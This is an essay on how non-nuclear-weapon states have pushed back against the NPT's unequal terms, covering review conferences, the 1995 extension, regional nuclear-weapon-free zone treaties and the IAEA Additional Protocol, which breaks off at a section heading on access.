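# How non-nuclear states have resisted unequal nuclear rules, from the Additional Protocol dispute to the nuclear ban treaty, and what this suggests for AI

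## The nuclear bargain and the promises made to keep it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may have nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, and 191 states now belong to it. Five of them may keep their nuclear weapons. The others have promised never to acquire any and accept inspections to verify this. In return, the five committed to negotiate on disarmament, and every party kept the right to civilian nuclear energy.

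States without nuclear weapons were complaining about this arrangement before the treaty was finished, mainly because their own obligations are precise and inspected, while those of the nuclear states are neither. Only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty. The rest have stayed and resisted, with mixed results. Their experience is relevant to artificial intelligence, where a few powerful states are again setting terms that others must decide whether to accept.

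### Two classes of state

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states had done so, and no others can qualify later: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. India exploded a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, so either would have to disarm and join the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Both have stayed outside it, as has Israel.

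| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not hand nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Must not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Need not accept inspections; may export nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states only under inspection | Must accept inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use; same rule on exports |
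| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a duty to help share it | Same right and duty |
| VI | Must pursue negotiations on disarmament | Same duty |

Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which lets the agency check the state's civilian nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states have signed only voluntary agreements. An amendment to the treaty needs a majority of all parties, including all five and every party then sitting on the IAEA's board, so the other 186 states cannot change the terms if any one of the five objects.

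The dispute over disarmament centers on a few words of Article VI. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", to bring about nuclear disarmament, and to reach a treaty on general disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. The phrase "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race, so the article gives no date for nuclear disarmament.

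The drafters left Article VI vague on purpose. Christopher Ford, then a US official, traced the negotiations in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). India, Nigeria and others wanted to tie the ban on new nuclear powers to actual disarmament by existing ones. American and Soviet negotiators refused, arguing that the link would endanger both aims. In 1965 the eight non-aligned members of the UN's disarmament committee settled for a treaty "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" against the arms race. Mexico later proposed a duty to negotiate in good faith towards a list of specific objectives, and the superpowers kept the good-faith wording but dropped the list. Instead of firm commitments, the United States suggested a periodic review at which parties could raise concerns about growing stockpiles.

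When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it and 21 states abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France, according to the list the IAEA printed at the time. Principle was only part of the reason, because some of the states pressing hardest for disarmament concessions had nuclear ambitions of their own, as Matthew Harries points out in Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics*. He still considers the sense of injustice acute and warns the nuclear powers not to treat it as a bluff.

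### The review conference and the practice of consensus

The review that the United States suggested became the review conference, which the parties have held roughly every five years since 1975. *NPT Review Conference 2026* (2026), from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, explains that the conference usually lasts four weeks in New York, with separate committees for disarmament, inspections and peaceful uses. The president, who has always come from a non-nuclear-weapon state, combines the committees' work into a single final document that assesses the past five years and lists what the parties intend to do next.

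The largest bloc at the meetings is the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), about 120 mostly developing states that agree on their positions beforehand and appoint one member to read them out. In 2026, Uganda spoke for it in the opening debate and Indonesia in the disarmament committee.

Parties adopt the final document by consensus, so it passes only if no state objects. As MP-IDSA observes, this in effect gives each party a veto. Because the document is a single package, a state that cannot accept one paragraph on, say, the Middle East also blocks everything the others have agreed about inspections and reactors.

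This is more a habit than a legal requirement. Under the draft rules of procedure, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), delegates must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the president must put off a vote for 48 hours and try again, after which a two-thirds majority can decide, or 128 states if all 191 parties vote. A few NAM members are outside the treaty, but the rest could plausibly reach 128 votes with a modest number of allies.

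It has good reason not to force a vote. A final document is a political text, so its disarmament passages matter only if the five nuclear-weapon states have agreed to them. Outvoting the five would produce stronger wording that no one would carry out. Voting would also deprive small groups, such as the Arab states, of most of their leverage. So the conferences still seek consensus and often fail to reach it. Of the eleven held up to 2026, only those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 ended with an agreed final document reviewing the treaty.

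### The 1995 extension

The treaty's first term was 25 years, after which Article X called for a conference to decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This was probably the most leverage the non-nuclear-weapon states would ever have, since the need to renew a treaty gives the five nuclear-weapon states a reason to show progress.

The supporters of indefinite extension had the votes. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1995) lists 111 sponsors for the draft that Canada put forward, already a majority of the parties, against 14 for a rival draft from Indonesia. Yet a bare majority would have left a large, unhappy minority inside a permanent treaty. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, recount that the parties wanted to decide without a vote if they could, and that Indonesia and South Africa made use of this by tying the extension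 to other commitments. On 11 May 1995 the conference adopted a package:

- A decision on the review process fixed a conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in the three years before it, and required the parties to look forward as well as back.
- A decision on "principles and objectives" promised a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, immediate talks on a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the five to cut their arsenals.
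- A decision on extension noted that a majority existed and made the treaty permanent.
- A resolution on the Middle East called for a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and urged every state in the region still outside the treaty to join.

The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution, and 14 Arab states, whose concern was Israel, then dropped their own draft. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that Arab states see the resolution as the reason they agreed to make the treaty permanent. According to a contemporary account by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Iran's ambassador went further and called the whole outcome a "conditional indefinite extension".

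The wording of the extension decision does not support the ambassador's claim. It emphasizes the other two decisions but attaches no consequence to a failure to carry them out. The five nuclear-weapon states got the permanent extension immediately, in exchange for promises to the other states. The conference could not even agree on a review of the treaty's first 25 years, largely because of a deadlock over disarmament.

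### The thirteen steps of 2000

The next conference opened in a bad mood. Talks on fissile material had gone nowhere, India and Pakistan had tested weapons, and the United States had failed to ratify the test ban. Even so, a group of middle-sized states that campaigned as the New Agenda Coalition, with Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa among its members, obtained stronger language on disarmament than any earlier conference had agreed. The United Nations' *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document* (2000) contains thirteen "practical steps", which in shortened form are:

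1. Early entry into force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.
2. No nuclear test explosions in the meantime.
3. Negotiations on a verifiable ban on producing fissile material for weapons, with the aim of finishing within five years.
4. A body to deal with nuclear disarmament inside the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva.
5. Irreversibility as a principle for disarmament and arms cuts.
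6. An "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their nuclear arsenals completely.
7. Further US-Russian treaties on long-range weapons (START II and III), and preservation of the treaty limiting missile defences.
8. Completion of a joint project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA, the Trilateral Initiative, on checking material from dismantled weapons.
9. Measures by all five: unilateral cuts, more openness, fewer short-range weapons, lower alert levels, a smaller role for nuclear weapons in defence policy, and a place for each of them in disarmament talks.
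10. International verification of fissile material that the military no longer needs.
11. General and complete disarmament as the final goal.
12. Regular reports by all parties on what they are doing under Article VI.
13. Better techniques for verifying disarmament.

Non-nuclear-weapon states keep returning to step 6, which is about getting rid of the weapons, whereas Article VI is about negotiating. But like Article VI, step 6 sets no date. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Finds Consensus, Issues Document* noted at once that the five nuclear-weapon states had accepted no time frame. The only timetable in the list, the five years in step 3, is for a negotiation.

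### The complaint and the reply

The parties did deliver some of this. They finished the test ban treaty in 1996, on schedule, but it has never entered into force because it still lacks ratification from nine states whose approval it requires. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) counts the United States, Russia and China among them. Neither the fissile material ban nor the Middle East zone exists. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

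The NAM's own list is longer and includes the modernisation of nuclear forces and the lack of a binding negative security assurance, which is a promise by the nuclear powers not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against states that have none. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026) insists that the treaty's permanent extension gave nobody a right to keep nuclear weapons permanently, and that carrying out Article VI is "neither optional nor conditional". The movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) asks for deadlines, and for reports from each of the five nuclear powers on warheads, delivery vehicles and fissile material in a form that others can compare.

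The nuclear-weapon states' first defense is that they have cut their arsenals. In his *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (2026), Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said his country had eliminated thousands of weapons since the 1990s. The cuts are real, but L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* cited an estimate that 12,241 warheads remained worldwide in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. Critics reply that states can shrink their arsenals and still intend to keep them permanently. At a Carnegie Endowment debate (2011), the legal scholar Daniel Joyner argued that the talks behind these cuts were arms control, not disarmament, and that the five nuclear-weapon states were therefore in breach.

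Their other answer is a legal one. Ford, Joyner's opponent in that debate, reads Article VI as only a duty to pursue negotiations. But in 1996 the International Court of Justice found an obligation to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament. Ford objects that the opinion was only advisory, that nobody had asked the court about Article VI, and that the drafters could have written "conclude" if they had wanted states to conclude negotiations.

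Ford has the stronger argument on deadlines, since the drafters considered specific measures and left them out. But his reading still leaves a duty to pursue negotiations, and it is hard to find anyone fulfilling it. Kimball wrote in June 2026 that no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits with one another, and that the five had forced any commitment to start negotiating out of that year's draft. Yeaw countered that Washington had offered talks and that Russia and China should negotiate. Russia and China blamed Washington for passing up a successor to New START.

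### Ways to resist without leaving

A party that finds the treaty unfair may withdraw on three months' notice, but it would lose the standing on which its neighbours' trust and much of its access to nuclear technology depend. The treaty cannot be amended without the consent of the five nuclear-weapon states. A state that stays has three other responses, each of which relies on a different rule.

The easiest way to resist is to refuse new obligations. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, needed each state's separate consent. The 2010 review conference confirmed that joining is a "sovereign decision" (text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences*, 2026). A government can keep refusing for decades while giving up little,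 but this doesn't bring it any disarmament.

A state can also block a review conference's final document by withholding agreement. This is more visible and more destructive, because the blocked document may contain promises the objector itself wanted. The five nuclear-weapon states have done this too, so a failed conference is not by itself evidence that states without weapons are resentful.

Dissatisfied states can also write their own rules. Article VII of the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves any group of states free to ban nuclear weapons from their region by treaty, and nothing prevented a larger group from drafting a worldwide ban in 2017. Outsiders cannot veto such a treaty, but the five recognized nuclear-weapon states do not have to sign it.

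## Regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, from 1967

In February 1967, more than a year before the NPT opened for signature, Latin American governments agreed a treaty banning nuclear weapons from their region. Four other regions have since created nuclear-weapon-free zones of this kind. Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse (2026), in *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order*, count 120 of the world's 195 states as having excluded nuclear weapons from their territory, although only 106 have ratified one of the five treaties. The British government funded their study, which draws on consultations with officials from every zone. The study is well informed about how the zones work, but it probably overstates their success slightly.

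### How a zone treaty works

Members of a zone treaty promise one another not to make, acquire, test or use nuclear weapons, and not to let anyone else station them on their territory. The ban on stationing goes further than the NPT, which NATO governments read as allowing a non-nuclear-weapon state to host an ally's bombs while the ally keeps control of them. Germany and Italy host American bombs on this basis.

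The treaties rely on the IAEA safeguards agreements that the NPT already requires of members for inspections, so joining most zones brings no extra inspectors. The treaties also give members a place to raise complaints. In Latin America, any member can raise a concern at the regular meetings of a permanent agency, OPANAL. In Southeast Asia, a commission of foreign ministers handles disputes. If the commission cannot settle a dispute, it may turn to the IAEA and, where peace is at risk, to the UN Security Council, according to *Southeast Asian Nuclear Weapon Free Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

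Each treaty binds only its members, so it comes with one or more protocols, which are short agreements for outside states to sign. The most important is for the five nuclear-weapon states, which by joining it agree to respect the zone and give its members a negative security assurance. The Latin American, South Pacific and African treaties have another protocol for outside countries that control territory in the region, such as France in Polynesia. Those that join agree to apply the ban in that territory. The South Pacific and African treaties also have a protocol against nuclear testing in the zone.

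A state that signs a protocol only announces that it intends to join. The promise becomes binding when the state ratifies, which in the United States requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Even then, a government may attach a reservation stating when it will not consider itself bound. For example, it might withdraw its promise from a zone member that attacks it alongside a nuclear-armed ally.

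| Treaty | Region | Opened | In force | States that have ratified | Nuclear-weapon states that have ratified the assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | State by state, from 1969 | 33 | All five |
| Rarotonga | South Pacific | 1985 | 1986 | 14 | All except the United States |
| Bangkok | Southeast Asia | 1995 | 1997 | 11 | None |
| Pelindaba | Africa | 1996 | 2009 | 43 | All except the United States |
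| Semipalatinsk | Central Asia | 2006 | 2009 | 5 | All except the United States |

### Latin America: joining in stages

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 nearly brought nuclear war to the Caribbean over weapons that no government in the region controlled. Six months later the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico called for a regional ban, and Mexico led the talks that produced the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

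Brazil and Argentina were the difficulty. They had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes and distrusted each other, and Brazil did not want the treaty to bind anyone until every neighbour and every outside power had accepted it. Mexico wanted it in force at once. Article 28 gave each of them what it wanted. By default, the treaty would take effect only after four things had happened:

1. Every state in the region had ratified it.
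2. Every outside state with territory in the region had ratified the protocol on territories.
3. Every state with nuclear weapons had ratified the protocol on assurances.
4. The members had concluded inspection agreements with the IAEA.

But any state could waive these conditions, and the treaty would then bind that state immediately, together with the others that had waived them.

Most governments used the waiver. By April 1969 the treaty was in force among eleven states, the number required to set up OPANAL. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, both without the waiver, so the treaty did not yet apply to them. Argentina signed but did not ratify.

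This went on for a quarter of a century. In 1975 Brazil's military government agreed to buy eight power reactors from West Germany, along with technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, both of which can also be used to make bombs. President Ernesto Geisel told his National Security Council that Brazil had no intention of building nuclear weapons but should leave the option open. The treaty also left room for nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, and a nuclear device built to dig a canal is hard to distinguish from a bomb.

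Military rule ended in Argentina and Brazil in the 1980s, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. They still disliked a treaty clause that let other members demand special inspections, because they expected it to cause disputes. With Chile, they proposed amendments that left such inspections to the IAEA alone. In 1994 Argentina ratified the treaty, and Brazil and Chile waived the remaining conditions. Cuba was the last country to ratify, in 2002.

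For 25 years the staged rule let Argentina and Brazil, the two states that mattered most, take credit for a treaty that did not restrain them. The alternatives would probably have been worse, though. If the treaty had needed every state's ratification, it would have bound nobody until 2002, and if it had bound each state on ratification, Brazil might well have stayed away. When their politics changed, the two countries could accept a treaty they had helped to write, and they did so before they accepted the NPT, which Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Januário notes in *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* that even in the decades when Brazil was wary of non-proliferation schemes, it considered Tlatelolco a force for good and the NPT unfair.

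This is also the only zone in which every outside state has ratified every protocol it was invited to join. France made the last of these ratifications in 1992. Some of the nuclear-weapon states attached declarations interpreting their promises, and Samuel and colleagues found that OPANAL still raises these declarations with them.

### The South Pacific: a response to testing

The United States, Britain and France all tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific, and France was still testing in Polynesia when the Treaty of Rarotonga opened for signature in 1985. The treaty therefore deals with contamination as well as weapons. It forbids members to dump radioactive waste at sea, and it was the first zone treaty with a protocol against testing.

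One member, Australia, is an umbrella state: it has no nuclear weapons but relies on an ally's for its defence. The treaty allows for this by letting each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft, which may be carrying nuclear weapons. New Zealand has refused such visits since the 1980s, while Australia has continued to receive American ships. Members of a zone can thus keep nuclear weapons off their soil and still depend on them for defence.

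The Soviet Union and China ratified the protocols open to them in the 1980s. The United States, Britain and France signed only in March 1996, two months after France's last test, and the United States has still not ratified. Other nuclear-weapon states attached reservations about transit, self-defence and what happens if a member breaks the treaty. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that the Pacific Islands Forum, the regional organisation that oversees the treaty, has little incentive to press Washington at present because the friction would outweigh the benefit of ratification.

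The zone is still growing. The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, joined in March 2025, leaving Palau and the Federated States of Micronesia as the main states still outside it. A newer argument concerns Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The treaty bans nuclear weapons but not naval reactors. Some members find the submarines hard to reconcile with the treaty's spirit, but they have shown little interest in renegotiating it.

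### Southeast Asia: the protocol nobody has signed

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had been trying to keep great-power rivalry out of its region since 1971, when its five founders declared a Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality during the Vietnam War. After the Cold War, ASEAN turned the nuclear part of that idea into a treaty, which the region's ten states signed in Bangkok in December 1995. Timor-Leste has since become ASEAN's eleventh member. The Star reported in *Asean foreign ministers adopt draft addendum to facilitate Timor-Leste's membership into bloc* (2025) that ministers had adopted a draft addendum to admit it.

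The treaty has worked without much trouble within the region. Officials recalled only one scare, around 2010, over Myanmar's possible interest in nuclear technology, and it came to nothing. But none of the five nuclear-weapon states has signed the protocol in three decades. They have signed protocols for other zones, so they do not object to zones as such, as The Diplomat's *Can the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone Bring China and the US* (2025) also notes. They object to two features of this zone, and the United Nations' *Treaty of Bangkok* lists both as going beyond the other zones.

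The treaty covers its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones as well as their land and coastal waters. An exclusive economic zone reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state controls fishing and minerals there, but foreign ships keep the freedom to sail. Southeast Asian governments chose this wide area because they wanted the nuclear-free region to include the surrounding seas. The area includes busy shipping routes and much of the South China Sea.

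The assurance is also wider than in other zones, where a nuclear-weapon state promises not to use nuclear weapons against the members. Here it would also promise not to use them anywhere inside the zone, which would protect the ships of other nuclear-weapon states that had signed. The promise would cover weapons fired from inside the zone at targets outside it, so an American submarine in the South China Sea could not launch a nuclear missile at anyone without breaking it.

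ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* gives three reasons for the deadlock. The first is that the boundaries of the continental shelves and exclusive economic zones in the South China Sea are unsettled. This is a real problem, because a signatory would not know where its promise applied and might seem to be endorsing one side's territorial claim. The second is that the treaty might hinder nuclear-powered ships. That fear looks exaggerated, because the treaty expressly preserves the freedoms of navigation in the law of the sea. The third is the ban on firing from within the zone. The two sides want different things here, because a nuclear-weapon state that hides missiles in submarines does not want to rule out firing from parts of the ocean.

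Diplomacy has made agreement harder. Some officials told Samuel and colleagues that ASEAN consulted the five nuclear-weapon states too little before 1995, and serious talks began only in 2012. A different member chairs ASEAN each year, so whoever leads the talks has only a year to make progress. For a long time ASEAN also insisted that all five states sign together and without reservations, although Russia, France and Britain had each submitted some. In July 2023 it agreed to explore letting one state sign first if that state promised in writing to attach no reservations.

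This opening suited China. In 2025 Malaysia held the chair, and its foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, reported several moves by the nuclear-weapon states. None of them had led to a signature by the middle of 2026, and the five stood roughly as follows:

- China was ready to sign without reservations, according to Hasan's account in The Sun's *China ready to sign SEANWFZ treaty without conditions, says FM*.
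- Russia also intended to sign, he said in July 2025, as The Sun Daily's *China, Russia to sign SEANWFZ treaty as US reviews decision* (2025) reported. He did not explain what had become of Russia's earlier reservations.
- The United States was reviewing the question, by the same account. In April 2026 Samuel and colleagues could add only a rumour that it was interested.
- Britain and France had reservations outstanding, and Thailand was talking to both, and to China, to understand why the nuclear-weapon states insisted on them.

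China would give up little by signing. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, or to use them at all against states that have none. The clause on firing from within the zone could in theory restrict its missile submarines, but China claims most of the South China Sea and may not regard those waters as part of anyone else's zone. In return it would gain goodwill from neighbours it has maritime disputes with, and the Western powers would look like the holdouts. DW's *Will nuclear powers help keep nukes out of Southeast Asia?* (2025) described the treaty as a possible diplomatic lever for Washington and Moscow as well as Beijing.

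ASEAN is partly responsible for the latest delay. In July 2025, when China was apparently willing to sign, ASEAN's ministers were still exploring whether to let one nuclear-weapon state sign alone, according to their communiqué, published by Malaysia's news agency, Bernama (2025). At their 2026 summit, ASEAN's leaders welcomed any nuclear-weapon state willing to sign and ratify without reservations, and encouraged experts on both sides to look for ways around the differences, as GMA News' *Southeast Asia to remain a nuclear weapon-free zone* reported. The treaty's commission again reviewed progress in the discussions when it met in Manila on 20 July 2026, according to *Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs Participates in the Meeting* (2026), from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

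### Africa: an early demand and a late treaty

African leaders declared in 1964 that they were ready to renounce nuclear weapons by treaty. France had been testing bombs in the Algerian Sahara, and newly independent governments did not want outside powers to use the continent for their own rivalry. The treaty took another 32 years, largely because South Africa's apartheid government was secretly building a bomb. South Africa made six and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991, which made the Treaty of Pelindaba possible in 1996.

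Pelindaba forbids even research on nuclear explosive devices. It also bans the dumping of radioactive waste, requires physical protection of nuclear material, and is the only zone treaty that forbids its members to attack nuclear installations. It took until 2009 to get the 28 ratifications it needed to enter into force, and ten of its 53 signatories have still not ratified.

The United States has signed the protocols on assurances and testing without ratifying either, and Spain has not signed the one on territories. African states regard Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a joint American and British military base, as part of Mauritius and therefore of the zone. When Britain signed the protocols, it declared that it did not accept this. Samuel and colleagues report that the commission in charge of the treaty has no settled procedure for raising such matters with outside powers. It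 has had a secretariat only since 2015, is short of staff, and receives reports of very uneven quality from member governments, some of which barely understand the commission's purpose.

### Central Asia and Mongolia

Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, all former Soviet republics, signed the newest zone treaty in 2006 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had exploded its first nuclear bomb. Kazakhstan inherited a large arsenal when the Soviet Union collapsed and had returned the last warheads to Russia by 1995. Its neighbours had uranium mines and waste to clean up. The zone is the only one that borders two nuclear-weapon states, and the only one in a region that once hosted so many nuclear weapons.

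It is the strictest zone on inspections because it alone requires every member to accept the Additional Protocol. It is also the most thinly staffed, with no secretariat and only a yearly meeting that members take turns hosting. Officials said they had difficulty finding and checking documents that their governments had already signed.

The protocol caused less trouble than Southeast Asia's, partly because the zone has no sea where submarines could hide. The United States, Britain and France still had one serious objection. The treaty leaves its members' earlier agreements intact, including a defence pact that some of them had with Russia, and the three states worried that Moscow might use the pact to bring nuclear weapons back. All five nuclear-weapon states signed the protocol in 2014, and only the United States has yet to ratify it.

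Mongolia lies between Russia and China and could not join the Central Asian zone, for geographical and legal reasons. It had hosted Soviet bases during the Cold War, which made it a possible nuclear target. In 1992 it declared itself a nuclear-weapon-free state, and in 2000 it passed a law forbidding anyone to station nuclear weapons on its territory or move them through it. The five nuclear-weapon states responded with political promises that have no legal force, in a joint statement that year and further declarations in 2012. They did not want other single states to ask for the same, so they told Mongolia that its case was unique.

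### Whether the zones have built norms

Supporters of the zones believe that when weak states agree on a rule among themselves and keep to it, stronger states gradually come to treat it as normal. This claim is now under official study. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for an expert report on existing and possible zones, including the long-proposed one in the Middle East. According to Nakamitsu's *Opening Remarks at Side Event* (2026), the only earlier study of this breadth dates from the 1970s, when there was one zone. The resolution allowed for 25 experts, but UNODA explains that the UN could afford only 15. The group includes experts from Mongolia, each of the five zones, China, France, Russia and Britain, but none from the United States. It scheduled its final session for July 2026.

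The assurances are the best evidence for the claim. The NAM has never got the binding worldwide assurance it wants, but through the zones 95 states have binding assurances from Britain, France, Russia and China, and 33 of them have one from the United States as well. The gain is limited because all five powers had already made similar political promises to NPT members in 1995, and because the reservations weaken the binding assurances. Still, a ratified protocol is harder to leave than a political promise, which a government can drop whenever it likes.

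The five nuclear-weapon states have mostly accepted zones that restrict them little. Four of them have ratified the protocol for landlocked Central Asia, but none has signed the one for Southeast Asia, which would limit where their submarines could fire missiles. The United States has not ratified any zone's protocols since Tlatelolco's. President Obama sent the South Pacific and African protocols to the Senate in 2011 and the Central Asian one in 2015, and the Senate has not approved any of them. Samuel and colleagues urge the five to engage more with zones, arguing that zones reduce the number of places where they might have to manage a nuclear crisis. If that is why the five sign, they are following their own interests, which the zones have not changed.

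The treaties' effect on their own members is similarly doubtful, since it is hard to name a government that stopped building a bomb because of one. Most members never wanted nuclear weapons, and the few that had them or came close gave them up before joining a zone. South Africa had dismantled its weapons five years before Pelindaba opened for signature. Kazakhstan was rid of its warheads eleven years before the Central Asian treaty, and Brazil and Argentina had been inspecting each other's nuclear facilities for three years before Tlatelolco bound them. South Asia and north-east Asia, where states face nuclear-armed rivals, have no zone.

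The treaties still have some use because governments change. A future president of Brazil or South Africa who wanted nuclear weapons would have to break a promise to the neighbours as well as to Washington, and those neighbours could no longer assume that they were safe without weapons of their own. Samuel and colleagues think the zones are valuable mainly because they keep nuclear weapons out of local rivalries. Their evidence comes largely from officials who work on the zones, but the argument is plausible, and it does not depend on what the nuclear-weapon states sign.

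Members have also been willing to accept rules from one another that they might resent from the great powers. Zone treaties have added bans on hosting weapons, dumping waste and attacking reactors that the NPT lacks, and many zone members later supported the worldwide ban of 2017. Brazil thought better of Tlatelolco than of the NPT, which suggests that it mattered who had written the rules, although Brazil was slower to let Tlatelolco bind it than its praise would imply. Central Asia provides clearer evidence. In 2006 five states there without nuclear weapons made the Additional Protocol compulsory for one another, while many non-aligned governments were refusing to let it become compulsory for everyone.

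## What the Additional Protocol adds to inspections

Almost every government that refused the Additional Protocol already admitted IAEA inspectors under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. These agreements follow a standard text from 1972, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). They work much like a financial audit. The state first reports all its nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium) and describes the plants that hold it. It then records what enters and leaves each part of a plant, periodically counts the stock and sends the results to the IAEA. Inspectors compare these accounts with the material, take their own measurements, and use cameras and seals to detect whether anything has moved between visits.

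On a routine inspection, the text lets inspectors see only the records and certain "strategic points" agreed with the state in advance. They may spend at most 50 inspector-days a year at a reactor. They give at least a day's notice at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others, but may make some visits unannounced.

The audit leaves out much of a nuclear programme. Uranium ore and equipment do not count as nuclear material. A state can build machines for enriching uranium without telling the agency, though it must report the plant where it plans to use them.

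These inspections can show that a state's declaration is correct (the listed material is where the state says it is), but they are much worse at showing that it is complete (the state has left nothing out).

### Iraq and North Korea

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT party with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Some of the work had been done in buildings that inspectors did not enter at Tuwaitha, a research centre the IAEA visited regularly. For twenty years the agency had checked declared facilities one at a time and had not searched for undeclared material elsewhere in a country.

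This was more a habit than a legal limit. The 1972 text covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful use, and its drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what the state reported. In July 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency, condemned Iraq for failing to declare material. Over the next two years the Board confirmed that inspectors should check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

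North Korea soon showed that this authority achieved little when a state refused to cooperate. In 1992 it gave the agency its first list of nuclear material, which did not match the inspectors' findings. They suspected that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Satellite images from a member state pointed to two undeclared sites where the inspectors hoped to test this by sampling the waste. The agency asked for a special inspection, which the 1972 text allows in addition to routine visits when a state's information is inadequate. In February 1993 the Board called access "essential and urgent". North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and in April the Board reported the country to the UN Security Council.

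The agency had not been looking in Iraq. In North Korea it found a discrepancy but could not resolve it without an international crisis. *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen, 2021) traces the later reform to both cases.

### The reform of 1993 to 1997

At the end of 1993 the agency's staff began a review called Programme 93+2, named after its starting year and intended length of two years. In February 1995 they presented the Board with a two-part package.

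The first part needed no new consent from states. The agency could assess a country's nuclear programme as a whole instead of plant by plant, and compare its declarations with published research, trade data and satellite images. It could also take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface, in places inspectors already visited.

The second part did need consent, because it called for information about places without nuclear material and regular access to them. The Board could not add such duties to existing agreements by a vote because, as Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich point out in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, a treaty binds only its parties. Instead, a committee open to all member states negotiated a model text, INFCIRC/540, which the Board approved in May 1997. By the end of 2025, protocols based on it were in force in 144 states, and Guinea and Somalia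 followed in 2026.

A few states argue that if the agency needed a protocol to look for undeclared activities, it has no right to look for them in a state that has not accepted one. But in 1991 the Board asked the agency to check that South Africa's declarations were complete, and in 1993 it asked for the same check in North Korea, both before anyone proposed a protocol. The agency holds that its right comes from the comprehensive agreement, and that the protocol provides better means of using it. If the objectors were right, a state without a protocol could stop the agency from investigating signs of a secret site.

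### The wider declaration

A state that brings the protocol into force has 180 days to make a much fuller declaration, and it must update most of it by 15 May each year. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, describes it as reaching from uranium mines to nuclear waste. The main items are:

- Research on producing or processing nuclear fuel that the government funds or controls, even if it uses no nuclear material.
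- Every building on a nuclear site, with a map and a description of what each one is for.
- Workshops and factories that make certain sensitive equipment, and the scale of their operations.
- Uranium mines, and large stocks of uranium too impure for the ordinary accounts.
- Exports of listed nuclear equipment, which the state reports every quarter.
- Plans for the nuclear industry over the next ten years.

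The export reports let the agency check one state's account against another's. If one country reports selling centrifuge components, the agency can ask the buyer's government to confirm the purchase. Private research is harder to cover. The government need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only where it concerns enrichment, reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) or certain kinds of waste.

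The Board can amend the lists of activities and equipment, and its changes take effect four months later without each state's separate approval. A government that signs therefore accepts some duties it has not yet seen.

### Access to more places

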